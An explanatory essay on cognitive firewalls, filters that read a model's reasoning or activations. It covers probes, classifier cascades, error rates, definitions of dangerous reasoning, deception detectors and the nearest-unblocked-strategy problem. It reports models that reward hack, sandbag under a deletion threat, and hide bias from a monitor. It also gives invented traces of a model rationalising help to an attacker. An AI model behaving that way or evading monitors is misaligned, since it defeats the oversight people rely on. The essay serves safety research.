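# Cognitive firewalls for AI models, and the problem of defining a dangerous thought

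## What a cognitive firewall is and what it acts on

A cognitive firewall is a filter that detects chosen patterns in an AI model's reasoning and blocks or redirects them before they complete. The name comes from computer networking, where a firewall inspects traffic and drops whatever breaks its rules. Most safety filters for language models judge the user's request, the reply, or both. A cognitive firewall acts on the steps that lead to the reply, on the theory that a model has to form a harmful plan before it can write it out or act on it. Choosing which patterns to block is hard because a model has to represent a poisoning whether it is refusing to help with one or helping a doctor treat one.

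The term "cognitive firewall" is new and loosely used. In *Reforming Artificial Intelligence*, Amiri Golilarz, Al Khatib and Rahimi (2025) proposed cognitive firewalls as "inhibitory circuits" inside an AI system that would stop it from modifying itself without permission or drifting towards goals of its own. The paper is a short conceptual note that has not been peer reviewed and includes no test. In *Cognitive Firewall*, Guida, Shikhhamzayev and colleagues (2026) built and tested a system with that name, but it filters dialogue and never reads the protected model's reasoning. Some systems that nobody calls cognitive firewalls come closer to the idea.

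### How a model produces text

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software then picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

Within a step, the model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the list using information from earlier tokens and passes it to the next layer. The lists produced at each layer are called activations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, gives an example with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer, or about 188,000 numbers for every token. A single number rarely means anything on its own, so researchers look for patterns across many of them.

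In a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones while the model produces a token. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a result computed in a late layer can therefore reach an early layer only if the model writes it down as a token and reads it back in. So the number of layers limits how many computations the model can do in sequence without writing anything, and longer work requires it to write down intermediate results.

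That scratch pad is the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. Users first obtained it by asking models to think out loud. Developers now train "reasoning models" to produce it at length, mostly by rewarding the final answer rather than the reasoning itself. Korbak and colleagues conclude that on sufficiently difficult tasks a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and that people can by default understand what it contains. They caution that this guarantees only that some of the reasoning appears in the text, and the incriminating part may not. They also note that researchers are developing architectures that carry out long reasoning in activations alone, and even this limited guarantee would not hold for those models.

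### Three things people call a thought

A model's "thoughts" may mean its written reasoning, the activations that accompany the writing, or computation that never appears in text. A firewall built for one of these can miss the others.

Written reasoning is the easiest to filter because a person or another model can read it, and an operator can point to the offending sentence afterwards. It sometimes reveals a plan to misbehave openly. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their training. But written reasoning can also mislead. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that a Claude model added 36 and 59 using two parallel computations, one estimating the rough size of the answer and the other working out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.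 It gave that explanation after the fact, but the researchers found a similar fault in chains of thought. When given a cosine too hard for it to compute, the model sometimes wrote that it had run a calculation, but the researchers could find no trace of one inside the model.

A model's activations contain more information than the text it writes, and they sometimes show what it will write later. The same study examined a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model had written any of the second line, its activations contained the planned rhyme, "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed that pattern, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". A firewall meant to stop a thought before it is complete needs some sign of where the thought is going.

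Models also do some computation that they never write down. In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers gave Claude the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and it answered 8. The word "spider" appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. For each word in the vocabulary, the researchers could find the activation pattern that makes the model more likely to say that word later, and they saw the pattern for "spider" partway through the layers. When they replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed to 6, which showed that the model was using the pattern to reach its answer. In another test, they told Claude to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. The copy contained no arithmetic, so a filter on that text would have missed the calculation, but the activations contained "nine"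 and, in later layers, "seven".

Activations are still only partly readable. Anthropic estimates that the word-linked patterns account for less than a tenth of the activity inside the model, and much of what the model does, including writing fluently and recalling simple facts, continues without them. The examples above also involve only short stretches of unwritten reasoning. A long plan probably has to pass through text at some point, for the reason about layers given above, and this is the best argument for filtering written reasoning. Korbak and colleagues leave open whether the worst harms require long plans.

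### The four parts of a firewall

Whatever it reads, a cognitive firewall needs four parts:

- a definition of the reasoning it forbids
- a detector, which scores how closely the reasoning under way matches the definition
- a threshold, the score above which the detector counts a thought as dangerous
- an intervention, which is what happens then

Cunningham and colleagues built a system that has all four, and they ran it on real traffic. It is only a partial cognitive firewall because, although it scores activations while the model is generating, its definition covers harmful content in the conversation and does not single out any kind of reasoning. Suppose a parent asks Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model this system guards, which cleaning products they must never mix.

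A "constitution", a written set of rules, defines what counts as dangerous, in this case for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers use the rules to generate and label example conversations, then train the detector on those examples. The detector doesn't use the rules directly, so in practice the labels define what counts as dangerous. Where the rules are vague about household chemistry, a person or program still has to label each example as dangerous or not.

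The detector is a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations. For each token *t* it takes the activations *a*, multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds everything up:

*z*ₜ = *w* · *a*ₜ + *b*

Here *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. The higher *z* is, the more the activations resemble those from harmful examples. A word like "poisonous" might raise the score for a token or two, so the system keeps a running average to prevent a single spike from deciding the result. This adds very little computation because the model has already produced the activations. In the paper's worked example, the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for even a small separate language model.

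Now the threshold, of which this system has two. If the probe's score passes the first, nothing stops yet. The system sends the conversation to a second and more expensive detector, an exchange classifier, meaning one that judges the reply together with the request it answers. Engineers call this arrangement a cascade. The system then combines the two scores:

*z*_final = 0.55 · *z*_probe + 0.45 · *z*_classifier

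Suppose the probe gives the parent's question +2, the classifier gives it −3, and the final threshold is zero (all three figures are invented). The weighted total is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, which is below the threshold, so the parent gets an answer. If the classifier had given −2, the total would have been +0.2 and the parent would have got a refusal.

The system intervenes by refusing queries. In a month-long trial from December 2025, it scored live traffic in the background. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal.

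Other interventions are less drastic. Anthropic's Fable 5 has classifiers on requests and outputs, and when one fires, a less capable model answers instead. According to Anthropic's support pages, the classifiers also check files and web search results, so text the user never typed can trigger them. Korbak and colleagues mention replacing a suspicious action with a safer one, or setting the case aside for closer review. A filter on reasoning can also steer the model during generation by editing its activations or inserting text. The swap of "spider" for "ant" was a laboratory example of steering.

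Fable 5 also gives some idea of how much the definition matters. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, including a "safety margin" of requests that were very likely harmless. It later rewrote the constitution to specify in detail which benign uses to allow, and retrained the classifier. In its own tests, switches to the weaker model over biology fell by about 85%. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally flags harmful requests and professional research that could serve harmful or benign purposes. If that holds up, most of the earlier blocking resulted from how broadly the company had chosen to define what the classifier should block.

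### Counting the mistakes

A detector produces a false positive when it flags harmless reasoning and a false negative when it misses dangerous reasoning. The table shows invented results for 10,000 requests, of which 100 involve dangerous reasoning.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous reasoning | 90 | 10 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Harmless reasoning | 198 (false positives) | 9,702 | 9,900 |
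| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the detector flags, here 198 out of 9,900, or 2%. The false-negative rate is the share of dangerous cases it misses, 10 out of 100, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are dangerous, 90 out of 288, or about 31%. So a detector that correctly passes 98% of harmless cases can still be wrong in more than two thirds of its blocks, because harmless cases are much more common than dangerous ones.

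Developers often publish a figure that is none of these. The 0.05% from Cunningham and colleagues is the share of all queries that were flagged, rightly or wrongly. This means that at most one in 2,000 queries was harmless and refused, but precision can't be calculated from the figure. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions. That percentage isn't comparable with the 0.05%, because a session can contain many queries.

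The false alarm rate of a filter that works during generation also depends on whether it is counted per token or per reply. Suppose a detector misfires on one harmless token in 10,000 and a single misfire ends the reply. If the misfires were independent, the filter would cut off nearly one in ten harmless replies of 1,000 tokens. Real misfires probably cluster, which would lower that share. Because false alarms add up over a reply, Cunningham and colleagues penalise confident ones heavily when they train the probe.

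### Blocking a thought and training it away

Developers can also try to train a model not to produce the unwanted reasoning. Training changes the model's weights, the learned numbers it uses in every computation. A firewall instead interrupts the reasoning when it occurs, without changing the weights.

Anthropic's product line illustrates this, though its filters act on requests and outputs. In June 2026, Anthropic announced a single underlying model under two names (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5, for the general public, came with classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor. Mythos 5, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, had some of those safeguards lifted. Both versions have the ability to find and exploit software flaws. An operator can therefore lift the filter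 for vetted users, or change what it covers within weeks, but whenever the filter misses something, the full ability is available.

Training also has weaknesses. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a Google DeepMind paper on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) argue that current methods of training models to refuse are not robust enough, which is why they add a monitor at run time. Korbak and colleagues warn that training aimed directly at the chain of thought can make it a less faithful record of how the model reaches its decisions. A firewall that checks written reasoning would then have worse evidence.

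Telling the model not to think about something does not keep the concept out of its activations either. Anthropic's researchers tried this in the same experiments that produced the spider example. The concept showed up in the activations less than when they asked Claude to concentrate on it, but much more than when they never mentioned it.

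## Defining a dangerous thought

A detector learns from examples that someone has to label, so a definition of a dangerous thought should be clear enough that two careful readers mostly agree on which pieces of reasoning fit it. Researchers have defined dangerous reasoning in four ways: by its topic, by whether it contains harmful detail that someone could use, by the reasoner's intent, and by its pattern of inference.

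### Four kinds of definition

A definition by topic is the easiest to apply, because the annotator needs only a list of subjects and the text. Llama Guard, a filter for what goes into and comes out of a model, sorts text into 14 categories such as violent crime and hate. But such a list also flags refusals and legitimate work. *HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang et al., 2026) cites tests in which Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation filter did much worse on reasoning traces, losing as much as 20 points out of 100 on F1, a score that combines precision with the share of dangerous cases caught. Reasoning traces mix safe sentences with unsafe ones and often mention harmful topics harmlessly. A topic list also misses harmful reasoning that mentions none of the listed subjects, such as a plan to befriend an employee and get a password out of him, which may read like office small talk.

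A definition by usable detail treats a thought as dangerous if a reader could act on it, whatever its subject. *GuardTrace-VL* (2025), a paper on filtering the reasoning of models that handle images as well as text, uses a three-step scale. Reasoning scores 1 if it gives detailed guidance for a harmful act, 0.5 if it shows willingness to help without concrete steps or gives innocent advice that someone could misuse, and 0 if it rejects the request or offers a safe alternative. Annotators need expertise to apply this definition, because only a specialist can tell a working method from a plausible-looking one, or knows how much of it is already in textbooks. The definition also wrongly catches safety work that needs the same details as an attack. For a firewall, the more serious problem is that it misses plans that are still forming, because they don't yet contain usable detail. By the time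 the detail appears, the model has already done the reasoning that the filter was meant to prevent.

Most people would call a thought dangerous because of what the thinker means to do. This definition could separate a poisoner from a doctor thinking about the same poison, but an annotator would need to know what the model intends, and models rarely write that down. Chacón Menke, Tan and Kamioka (2025), in *Annotating the Chain-of-Thought*, collected reasoning from four openly available models as they answered harmful prompts, and had another model label 52,473 sentences. It marked 7,221 of them as detailing a harmful method and only 168 as stating an intention to go along with a harmful request. A filter that relied on stated intentions would have had few sentences to flag. Defining danger by intention also leaves out harm nobody intended, such as a careless answer to someone who turns out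 to be an attacker, and it may wrongly include a murderer's plans in a detective story the model is writing.

The last kind of definition treats a dangerous thought as a pattern of inference. Kakkar and colleagues developed a set of 16 labels for such patterns, ten of them for harmful ones, after reading 691 sentences from 13 reasoning traces by hand. In "refusal suppression", the model recognises that it should refuse but carries on anyway. In "intent rationalization", it attributes a benign motive to the user to justify helping. Patterns like these suit a firewall because they can appear before any harmful content does.

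Annotators need to see the whole trace to apply the labels. Kakkar and colleagues give the example of a sentence warning that an activity is illegal, which counts as "risk acknowledgement" if the model then refuses and as "performative safety" if it then helps. Annotators also need a separate definition of harm. "Task decomposition" means breaking the *harmful* task into steps, and without the word "harmful" the label would cover nearly every plan a model makes. Early warning patterns are also often missing. In 70% of the traces that reached harmful content, the five sentences before it contained no safety language or excuse-making.

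With some training, people can apply these labels fairly consistently. Kakkar and colleagues tested 12 candidates and kept the eight who scored above 60%. The eight worked in two groups, with agreement of 0.74 and 0.80 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then labelled all 56,931 sentences in the dataset for $22.38. Detectors were less accurate on fine distinctions. Probes scored above 85 points on F1, averaged over the labels, when choosing only between harmful and safe, but between 46 and 50 with all 16 labels. The best model trained for the 16-label task reached 64. Every trace in the dataset comes from a model that went at least partly along with a harmful request, so these figures don't show how often the labels would be applied to ordinary work.

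### One breach, four traces

Suppose intruders stole customer records from a retailer through a flaw in its web server software. The maker of the software had published a fix two months earlier, and the retailer hadn't installed it. The story has been in the news. Four people ask a model about it, and before answering, the model writes the following traces (all invented):

- For a student: "The user is writing an essay about the breach. The intruders used a flaw that already had a fix. I'll explain why companies are slow to install fixes and who paid for the delay."
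- For a defender: "The user looks after forty servers that run the same software. The intruders used a flaw that already had a fix. I'll take them at their word and write a check that shows which servers are still exposed." The trace then continues with the check.
- Before a refusal: "The user wants to do this to another shop. The intruders used a flaw that already had a fix, so it would only work on a shop that hasn't installed it. I shouldn't help find one. I'll decline."
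- For a would-be attacker: "The user wants to do this to another shop. The intruders used a flaw that already had a fix, so it would only work on a shop that hasn't installed it. They say it's an authorised test. I'll take them at their word and look for one."

A good filter would block the attacker's trace and allow the other three. The table gives the verdicts an annotator would probably reach if the forbidden topic were cyberattacks, the forbidden intention were the model's own, and the forbidden pattern were attributing a benign motive to the user to justify helping.

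| Trace | Right verdict | Topic | Usable detail | Intention | Pattern of inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | Allow | Block | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Defender | Allow | Block | Block | Allow | Unclear |
| Refusal | Allow | Block | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Attacker | Block | Block | Allow so far | Unclear | Block |

Judging a thought by how much usable detail it contains misclassifies the two cases that matter most. The defender's check would count as dangerous because it would find exposed servers no matter who owned them, while the attacker's trace would count as safe because it doesn't yet contain anything a reader could use.

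Defining a dangerous thought by the model's intention seems better, but an annotator then has to judge whether the model believes its stated aim. In the attacker's trace, that aim is to help with an authorised test, which could be an excuse. Using the user's intention instead would block the refusal as well as the attacker's trace, since both users asked for the same thing.

The pattern definition has difficulty separating the defender's trace from the attacker's because the model's inference has the same form in both. The model takes the user at their word, which is reasonable for someone who looks after forty servers but hardly reasonable for someone who began by asking to rob another shop. To tell the two apart, the annotator needs the original request and perhaps some evidence of who the user is.

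A developer can combine definitions. A filter that required both the topic and the pattern before blocking would stop the attacker and leave only the defender's case in doubt. Anthropic's rewritten biology rules for Fable 5 are a similar combination, because they name permitted uses inside a restricted topic. Cases like the defender's remain difficult under any of these rules. They are hard negatives, harmless cases that closely resemble harmful ones, and filters make many of their mistakes on them.

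### Two traces with the same beginning

The refusal and the attacker's trace begin with the same two sentences. A firewall that works during generation has to classify those sentences before the third appears, so its training data needs a label for them, and the right label isn't obvious.

If each sentence inherits the label of its whole trace, the same opening words can be labeled harmless in one example and dangerous in another. A detector that reads only the opening cannot match both labels, so with ordinary training it learns how often traces with that opening turn harmful. If one in ten does, the opening's score should settle near 0.1. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) treats filtering as this kind of forecast, estimating from part of an output whether the whole will turn out harmful. The developer then has to decide whether a 10% chance of harm is enough to stop a model that would have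 refused nine times out of ten.

Alternatively, annotators can mark the point where the text turns harmful. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which describes a filter for model replies, labels every token before that point as safe and every token from there on as unsafe, and leaves replies that annotators dispute out of training. The shared opening then gets the same label in both traces, which removes the contradiction. This labeling also teaches the filter to react only once the harm has begun.

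*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes an automatic method for finding the point where a reply already labelled unsafe turns harmful. It cuts the reply off after each token, has several models continue from there, and counts how often the continuations are unsafe. Because models sometimes produce harmful content from an innocent beginning, a separate model must also judge the text unsafe at that point. The first token that fails both tests marks the turn. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) questions whether labels on single tokens are reliable enough to be the standard, and instead has annotators judge each sentence after reading everything up to it. It also notes that most unsafe replies turn harmful almost at once. A detector trained on them has therefore seen few of the long innocent openings it would need to handle the breach example.

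*NExT-Guard* (2026) compared detectors with human annotators, who marked the first explicitly risky token in 300 replies. Two detectors trained on token labels, Qwen3Guard and SCM, tended to intervene before that token, which the paper attributes to a reliance on keywords. The paper is promoting a rival detector, and it used replies in which the unsafe part was easy to locate. Intervening early also isn't clearly a fault in a firewall, which is meant to act before the harm is complete. But if the detectors were reacting to keywords, they would also have cut off a refusal that contained the same words.

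These methods all deal with replies, but reasoning traces pose the same difficulty. An annotator who marks a warning as "performative safety", a label described by Kakkar and colleagues, has read what the model did next, while a live filter has to judge the warning without that information. Activations don't necessarily allow an earlier verdict. Chacón Menke and colleagues found that the activation pattern for "this prompt is harmful" was also active during the first few tokens of reasoning about safe prompts, and usually faded as the model took in more context. They suggest that the model may be running a routine check, which a firewall would interrupt if it reacted to the first sign of the pattern. Developers can choose a training loss that tolerates openings shared by safe and harmful reasoning, but they still have to decide how early the filter should intervene.

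### Intentions and algorithms

Some dangerous reasoning involves no forbidden topic or harmful detail. A model engaged in strategic deception, which means planning to mislead people to reach a goal, may write only polite reports about its work. A filter for deception therefore depends heavily on defining dangerous thoughts by intention. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, a 2025 essay by Eleni Angelou and Lewis Smith, argues that intentions may be hard to find in a model's activations even when researchers understand the activations well.

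People predict each other's behaviour by attributing beliefs, desires and plans to one another. Philosophers call this the intentional stance, and users often take it towards language models, for example when they say that a model thinks it is still 2024. An algorithmic description explains how a system produces its behaviour, including what it computes and how it uses the result. "The model is deceiving its user" is an intentional description, while "this pattern is active in layer 20" is an algorithmic one. Detecting deceit from a model's activations requires a way to infer intentional descriptions from algorithmic ones.

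Sometimes a thought is easy to identify in a model's activations. Researchers have found a "refusal direction" in language models, a particular combination of activation values that reliably makes a model refuse. An observer can measure how strongly it is active and report that the model has decided to refuse. Angelou and Smith call this a simple correspondence. If deception had one, a detector would need to measure only a single quantity.

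Angelou and Smith see no reason to assume that each fact or intention corresponds to a single part of a model's computation. A model might represent the same fact in several ways, depending on how the user phrases a question. An intention might consist of simpler states, which themselves consist of simpler ones, or no part of the computation might correspond to it at all. A chess program that searches ahead through possible moves knows, in a useful sense, that one move is better than another. That knowledge comes out of the search as a whole, and an observer couldn't read it from any single fact about the algorithm. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle imagined a visitor to Oxford who has seen the colleges, libraries and offices, and then asks where the University is. The University is the way those parts are organised, so he won't find it as a separate building. Angelou and Smith suggest that searching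 for the "deception" part of a model might be the same kind of mistake.

As a way forward, they split strategic deception into abilities that it probably requires, in the hope that some of these have simple correspondences:

- a picture of the world that includes what other people believe and how they will react
- a picture of itself, including whether it is in training, in testing or in real use
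- a picture of the user's preferences and circumstances
- the pursuit of a goal over a long time
- reasoning that its overseers can't see

Models already show several of these abilities to some degree, so researchers can collect examples and train a classifier for each ability without waiting for a model to scheme against them. But models also use these abilities for ordinary tasks. A model uses a picture of its user when it guesses what a pupil has misunderstood, and it pursues a goal over time when it organises a month of work. A firewall that blocked any one of these abilities would block much useful work, so it would have to recognise some dangerous combination of them, and Angelou and Smith don't say which.

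Readers of the essay objected that it asked for too much. One predicted that many halfway solutions would have great practical value even if nobody ever connected the two levels of description. Another proposed the narrower target of detecting when a model believes one thing and writes the opposite, since models seem to represent some simple facts, such as Paris being the capital of France, in a way that researchers can locate. Smith replied that this might not extend to a belief such as "this safeguard is adequate". He also raised the bullshitter, who tells people what they want to hear and doesn't care whether it is true. A detector that compares statements with beliefs could miss him.

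But Smith conceded that a probe trained on labelled examples of a particular bad behaviour might not need any account of how intentions relate to algorithms. It would still need the labels, and labelling a statement as a lie means claiming that the speaker believed otherwise. This seems right.

### Why confident labels of deception are scarce

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), all of Google DeepMind, argue that researchers lack examples of real strategic deception. To test a detector, they argue, researchers need transcripts they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Existing collections don't provide these, because a transcript that looks deceptive often has another explanation.

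Misleading behaviour can come from habit. A stick insect misleads birds with the shape of its body, and a dog may learn that whining at the door gets it into the garden, without thinking about what its owner believes. Only a poker player who bluffs is deceiving strategically, because the player considers what the opponent believes and would play differently against someone else. To find out whether the dog is more like the insect or the poker player, an observer has to change the circumstances. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, the whining is probably a habit. Researchers once trained a model to give wrong answers whenever the user's name was Alice, and it probably did so without any aim of changing what Alice believed.

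Other cases are harder to classify. In one experiment, a model summarised loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decisions. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, and the monitor missed it. The model may have planned this, or it may have picked up a tendency to write harshly about some people without planning to. Smith and colleagues expect the second, simpler explanation to be correct but say that only further investigation could settle the question.

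Role-play is another common explanation, because researchers often obtain deceptive transcripts by giving a model a part. In one scene from MASK, a benchmark for honesty under pressure, the model is a secret agent guarding classified documents, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that everything was secure and described its own posture and steady voice. By MASK's criteria the answer is dishonest, but it reads like fiction, and writing a character who lies is not lying. Smith and colleagues asked several models whether they would expect to see these prompts in real use, and the larger and newer models mostly found them implausible. When asked who had probably written the prompts, Gemini often guessed an AI safety researcher. The researchers acknowledge that the question itself may have prompted this suspicion, so it remains uncertain how the model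 interprets the scene while playing it.

Instructions can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a rival model, and it described itself as Qwen. They then told it to stop role-playing and say something about itself. That request almost always made Gemini drop its role after a MASK scene, but it rarely worked after the Qwen instruction. The researchers had to argue at length or use contrived prompts before Gemini stopped describing itself as Qwen. When they had asked it only to *pretend* to be Qwen, it stopped easily. An annotator who compared Gemini's answers with and without the instruction would record a lie about its identity. Smith and colleagues think the instruction had changed its belief, in which case the answer was honest.

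Observers can work out what an animal believes because they know roughly what it wants and can watch what it does. They are unsure what a language model wants or believes, and in a plain conversation they can only see what it says. Labels can be wrong even when the transcript contains the relevant facts. In another MASK scene, a visitor asks a church's assistant whether the staff know of any rodents in the building. The model admitted that they did, then made up reassuring details about where the animals were. MASK labeled this honest because the model told the truth about the one fact that the benchmark checks. A second model that read the whole transcript labeled it a lie, and when Smith and colleagues reviewed such disagreements by hand, they often sided with the second model.

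They considered five ways round the problem and found each useful but insufficient. Researchers could look for statements that the model knows to be false, which are much easier to produce than strategic deception, but they would still have to establish what the model knows. They could train a false belief into a model, but would then have to check whether the model actually believed it. They could study misbehaviour that arises by itself, for example in agents that cheat on their tasks. When an agent's actions contradict its words, that is good evidence, but such cases tend to have more competing explanations.

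The chain of thought offers better material, and the most relevant to a firewall that reads written reasoning. When a model writes out its plan to deceive someone, annotators rarely need to argue about the label. Smith and colleagues accept such labels for current models, but they worry that a detector tested only on these cases might be responding to talk about deception, and that the tests wouldn't show how it handles deception the model doesn't write down.

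The remaining hope is that a detector trained on simple cases will also work on serious ones. Smith and colleagues say that researchers have no way to check this, though they don't predict that it will fail. They also say that operators would want evidence before they paused or withdrew a model because a detector flagged it.

### Lie detectors and unfamiliar lies

Researchers can at least test whether a detector trained on some kinds of lie recognises other kinds. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues did this in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, published on Anthropic's alignment blog in August 2026. Earlier detectors had done badly on unfamiliar lies, perhaps partly because they had learned from text that the model itself would never have written. Hopkins and colleagues therefore got models to produce their own lies, and collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model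 families in 12 settings.

The researchers first asked a question neutrally and recorded the answer as the model's belief. Then they asked again under pressure, for example after giving the model an employer to protect, and looked for a contradiction. In one setting, a chess-playing model chose a weaker move after reading in its instructions that its operators would delete it if it played too well. In another, the researchers taught a model by example that a star marked the correct answer, then put the star next to a wrong one. The model picked the starred answer and defended it with arguments about the subject matter, without mentioning the star.

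When GPT-5 reviewed the candidate lies with access to all the known facts, about 25% of the labels changed. The researchers found it difficult to trust even their best labels. They had instructed GPT-5 to judge the content and not to infer intent, so the labels show whether a statement conflicts with known facts, but not whether the model was strategically deceiving anyone. One person checked GPT-5's verdicts against her own, on only about ten examples per category.

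Hopkins and colleagues made the detectors by fine-tuning models from Google's Gemma 3 family on transcripts that ended with a question such as "Did you lie?" The model had to answer with a single letter for yes or no. They trained on half of the categories of lie, with roughly 5,000 examples each time, and tested on the other half. They report AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen truth. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

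The detector improved from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in its training data, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds, barely better than a Gemma model with a suitable prompt and no extra training. Neither longer training nor more varied data closed the gap. The detector did better on new lies that superficially resembled the ones it was trained on. For example, a detector trained on models that falsely denied one ability also recognised models that played chess badly on purpose, since both involve pretending to be less able. Training on factual lies didn't carry over to role-play.

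Some large models did very well without training for this task. Qwen3-235B scored 0.98 to 0.99 when the researchers asked it to judge the transcripts. In some settings, though, the instructions openly told the model being judged to lie, and anyone reading the whole transcript could see this. Part of the score may also reflect Qwen and GPT-5 reading transcripts in the same way.

Hopkins and colleagues offer three explanations for the failure on new lies, none of which they tested directly. The first is that the model may have no access to the real cause of its answer. If the process that picked the starred option shares no information with the one that wrote the justification, the model can't report what happened, even if trained to confess. The other two, which come from Smith and colleagues, are that some of the lies may have been habits and that some of the pressure may have changed the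 model's beliefs. In each case the detector could score well in training by learning to recognise the setting. The study used a light form of fine-tuning and artificial settings, so other methods might do better. Based on its results, a developer would be wiser to build a filter for one named behaviour, such as denying an ability, than one for lying in general.

Probes on activations can also learn the wrong thing from correct labels. If every training example comes from a model following instructions to answer truthfully, the true answer is always the same as the answer the instructions prescribe, so a probe that separates true from false may have learned either one. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) calls this "perfect aliasing". When the instructions call for a lie, the two answers differ, and a probe that follows the prescribed answer scores below 0.5 as a truth detector, even if the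 model still represents the truth somewhere in its activations. In one comparison, two probes that were both perfect on fresh examples of truthful answering scored 0.080 and 0.986 on a further set of trials, so the researchers could not have chosen between them using the truthful examples alone.

*Rift* (2026), a preprint, reports a much more favourable result, an AUROC of 1 for separating truthful answers from lies that the model invented itself, using a single measure of the activations called residual rank. The model chose whether and how to lie, and its lies were just as detectable when it was told to hide them. But the truthful answers came from a separate cooperative condition, so the measure may partly be picking up differences between the two conditions. Residual rank can also rise with the length of the text, which is why the paper doesn't attribute the even higher values for hidden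 lies to concealment. A harder test would compare lies with truthful answers of the same length given under the same instructions, and then try the measure on a kind of lie not used to develop it.

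## Whether permitted thoughts can add up to a forbidden plan

A detector trained on reliable labels for deception might recognise every deceptive thought in its training data and still allow each of the thoughts that make up a harmful plan. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that a capable system could replace a blocked plan with an equally harmful one made of permitted thoughts. They rely on reasoning and analogy, with little direct evidence, because they are mostly concerned with systems more capable than those that existed when they wrote.

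### The nearest unblocked strategy

Yudkowsky's version is about choices. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, considers a system that picks whichever option *x* has the highest score, *U*(*x*). The developers dislike the winning option, *X*, and add a penalty *P* that they think covers everything like it. The system now looks for the highest value of

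*U*(*x*) − *P*(*x*)

and may settle on *X*′, the option most similar to *X* that the penalty misses. Whatever made *X* score well probably makes *X*′ score well too.

Suppose a model runs a complaints desk and scores higher when fewer complaints are open. The developers add a rule that deducts 100 points for closing a complaint nobody has dealt with.

| Option | Score before the rule | Score after the rule |
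|---|---|---|
| Close complaints nobody has dealt with | 95 | −5 |
| Merge many complaints into one and deal with that one | 90 | 90 |
| Make the complaints form harder to find | 85 | 85 |
| Fix the faults people complain about | 60 | 60 |

The model used to close complaints and now merges them. The rule worked as written, and it lowered the model's score by five points. The developers would need two more rules to make fixing the faults the highest-scoring option, and it would stay the highest only until the model found another option that scored more than 60.

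Yudkowsky's example is a system whose goal is to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin, and the programmers attach a penalty of 100 to that. It moves on to cocaine, then to a drug the penalties don't cover, then to paying other people to administer the heroin, and the programmers add a new penalty each time. Eventually it goes back to helping with the garbage and the problem seems solved, until a still more capable version works out how to make brains produce their own opiates. The programmers had tested their penalties only against options the system could think of at the time.

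A system will keep finding ways around blocks only if it is searching for whatever meets some criterion, so that it moves on to the next candidate when one is blocked. The domain must also be too rich for anyone to list the alternatives. In noughts and crosses, a ban on the centre square holds because anyone can check the other eight squares and see that none of them works like the centre. Yudkowsky adds a third condition, that the developers cannot say exactly what they value. Chess programmers can say exactly which final positions count as a win, so they don't have to keep patching the program's definition of good play.

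Businesses often behave like this, adopting the nearest legal practice when a law bans a profitable one. In a comment on Stuart Armstrong's *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a reader quotes Douglas Lenat's account of an early software case, his program Eurisko, which designed fleets for a naval wargame. Each fleet had to hold some ships back as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships for this and swapped them with damaged front-line ships. The organisers made swapping slower from 1982, but according to Lenat the new rules opened more loopholes than they closed. In one, a damaged ship sank itself to keep the fleet agile.

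Eurisko searched for ways to win, but it is less clear whether a language model searches in the same sense. One commenter on the Arbital page agreed that maximising a goal subject to ad hoc exceptions looks "totally doomed", but expected sensible developers to build something else for that reason. Yudkowsky replied that even designs meant to avoid this would probably end up maximising in this way. An agent that works on a task for hours and tries again whenever something fails comes much closer to meeting his conditions than a model that answers a single question and stops, which hardly meets them.

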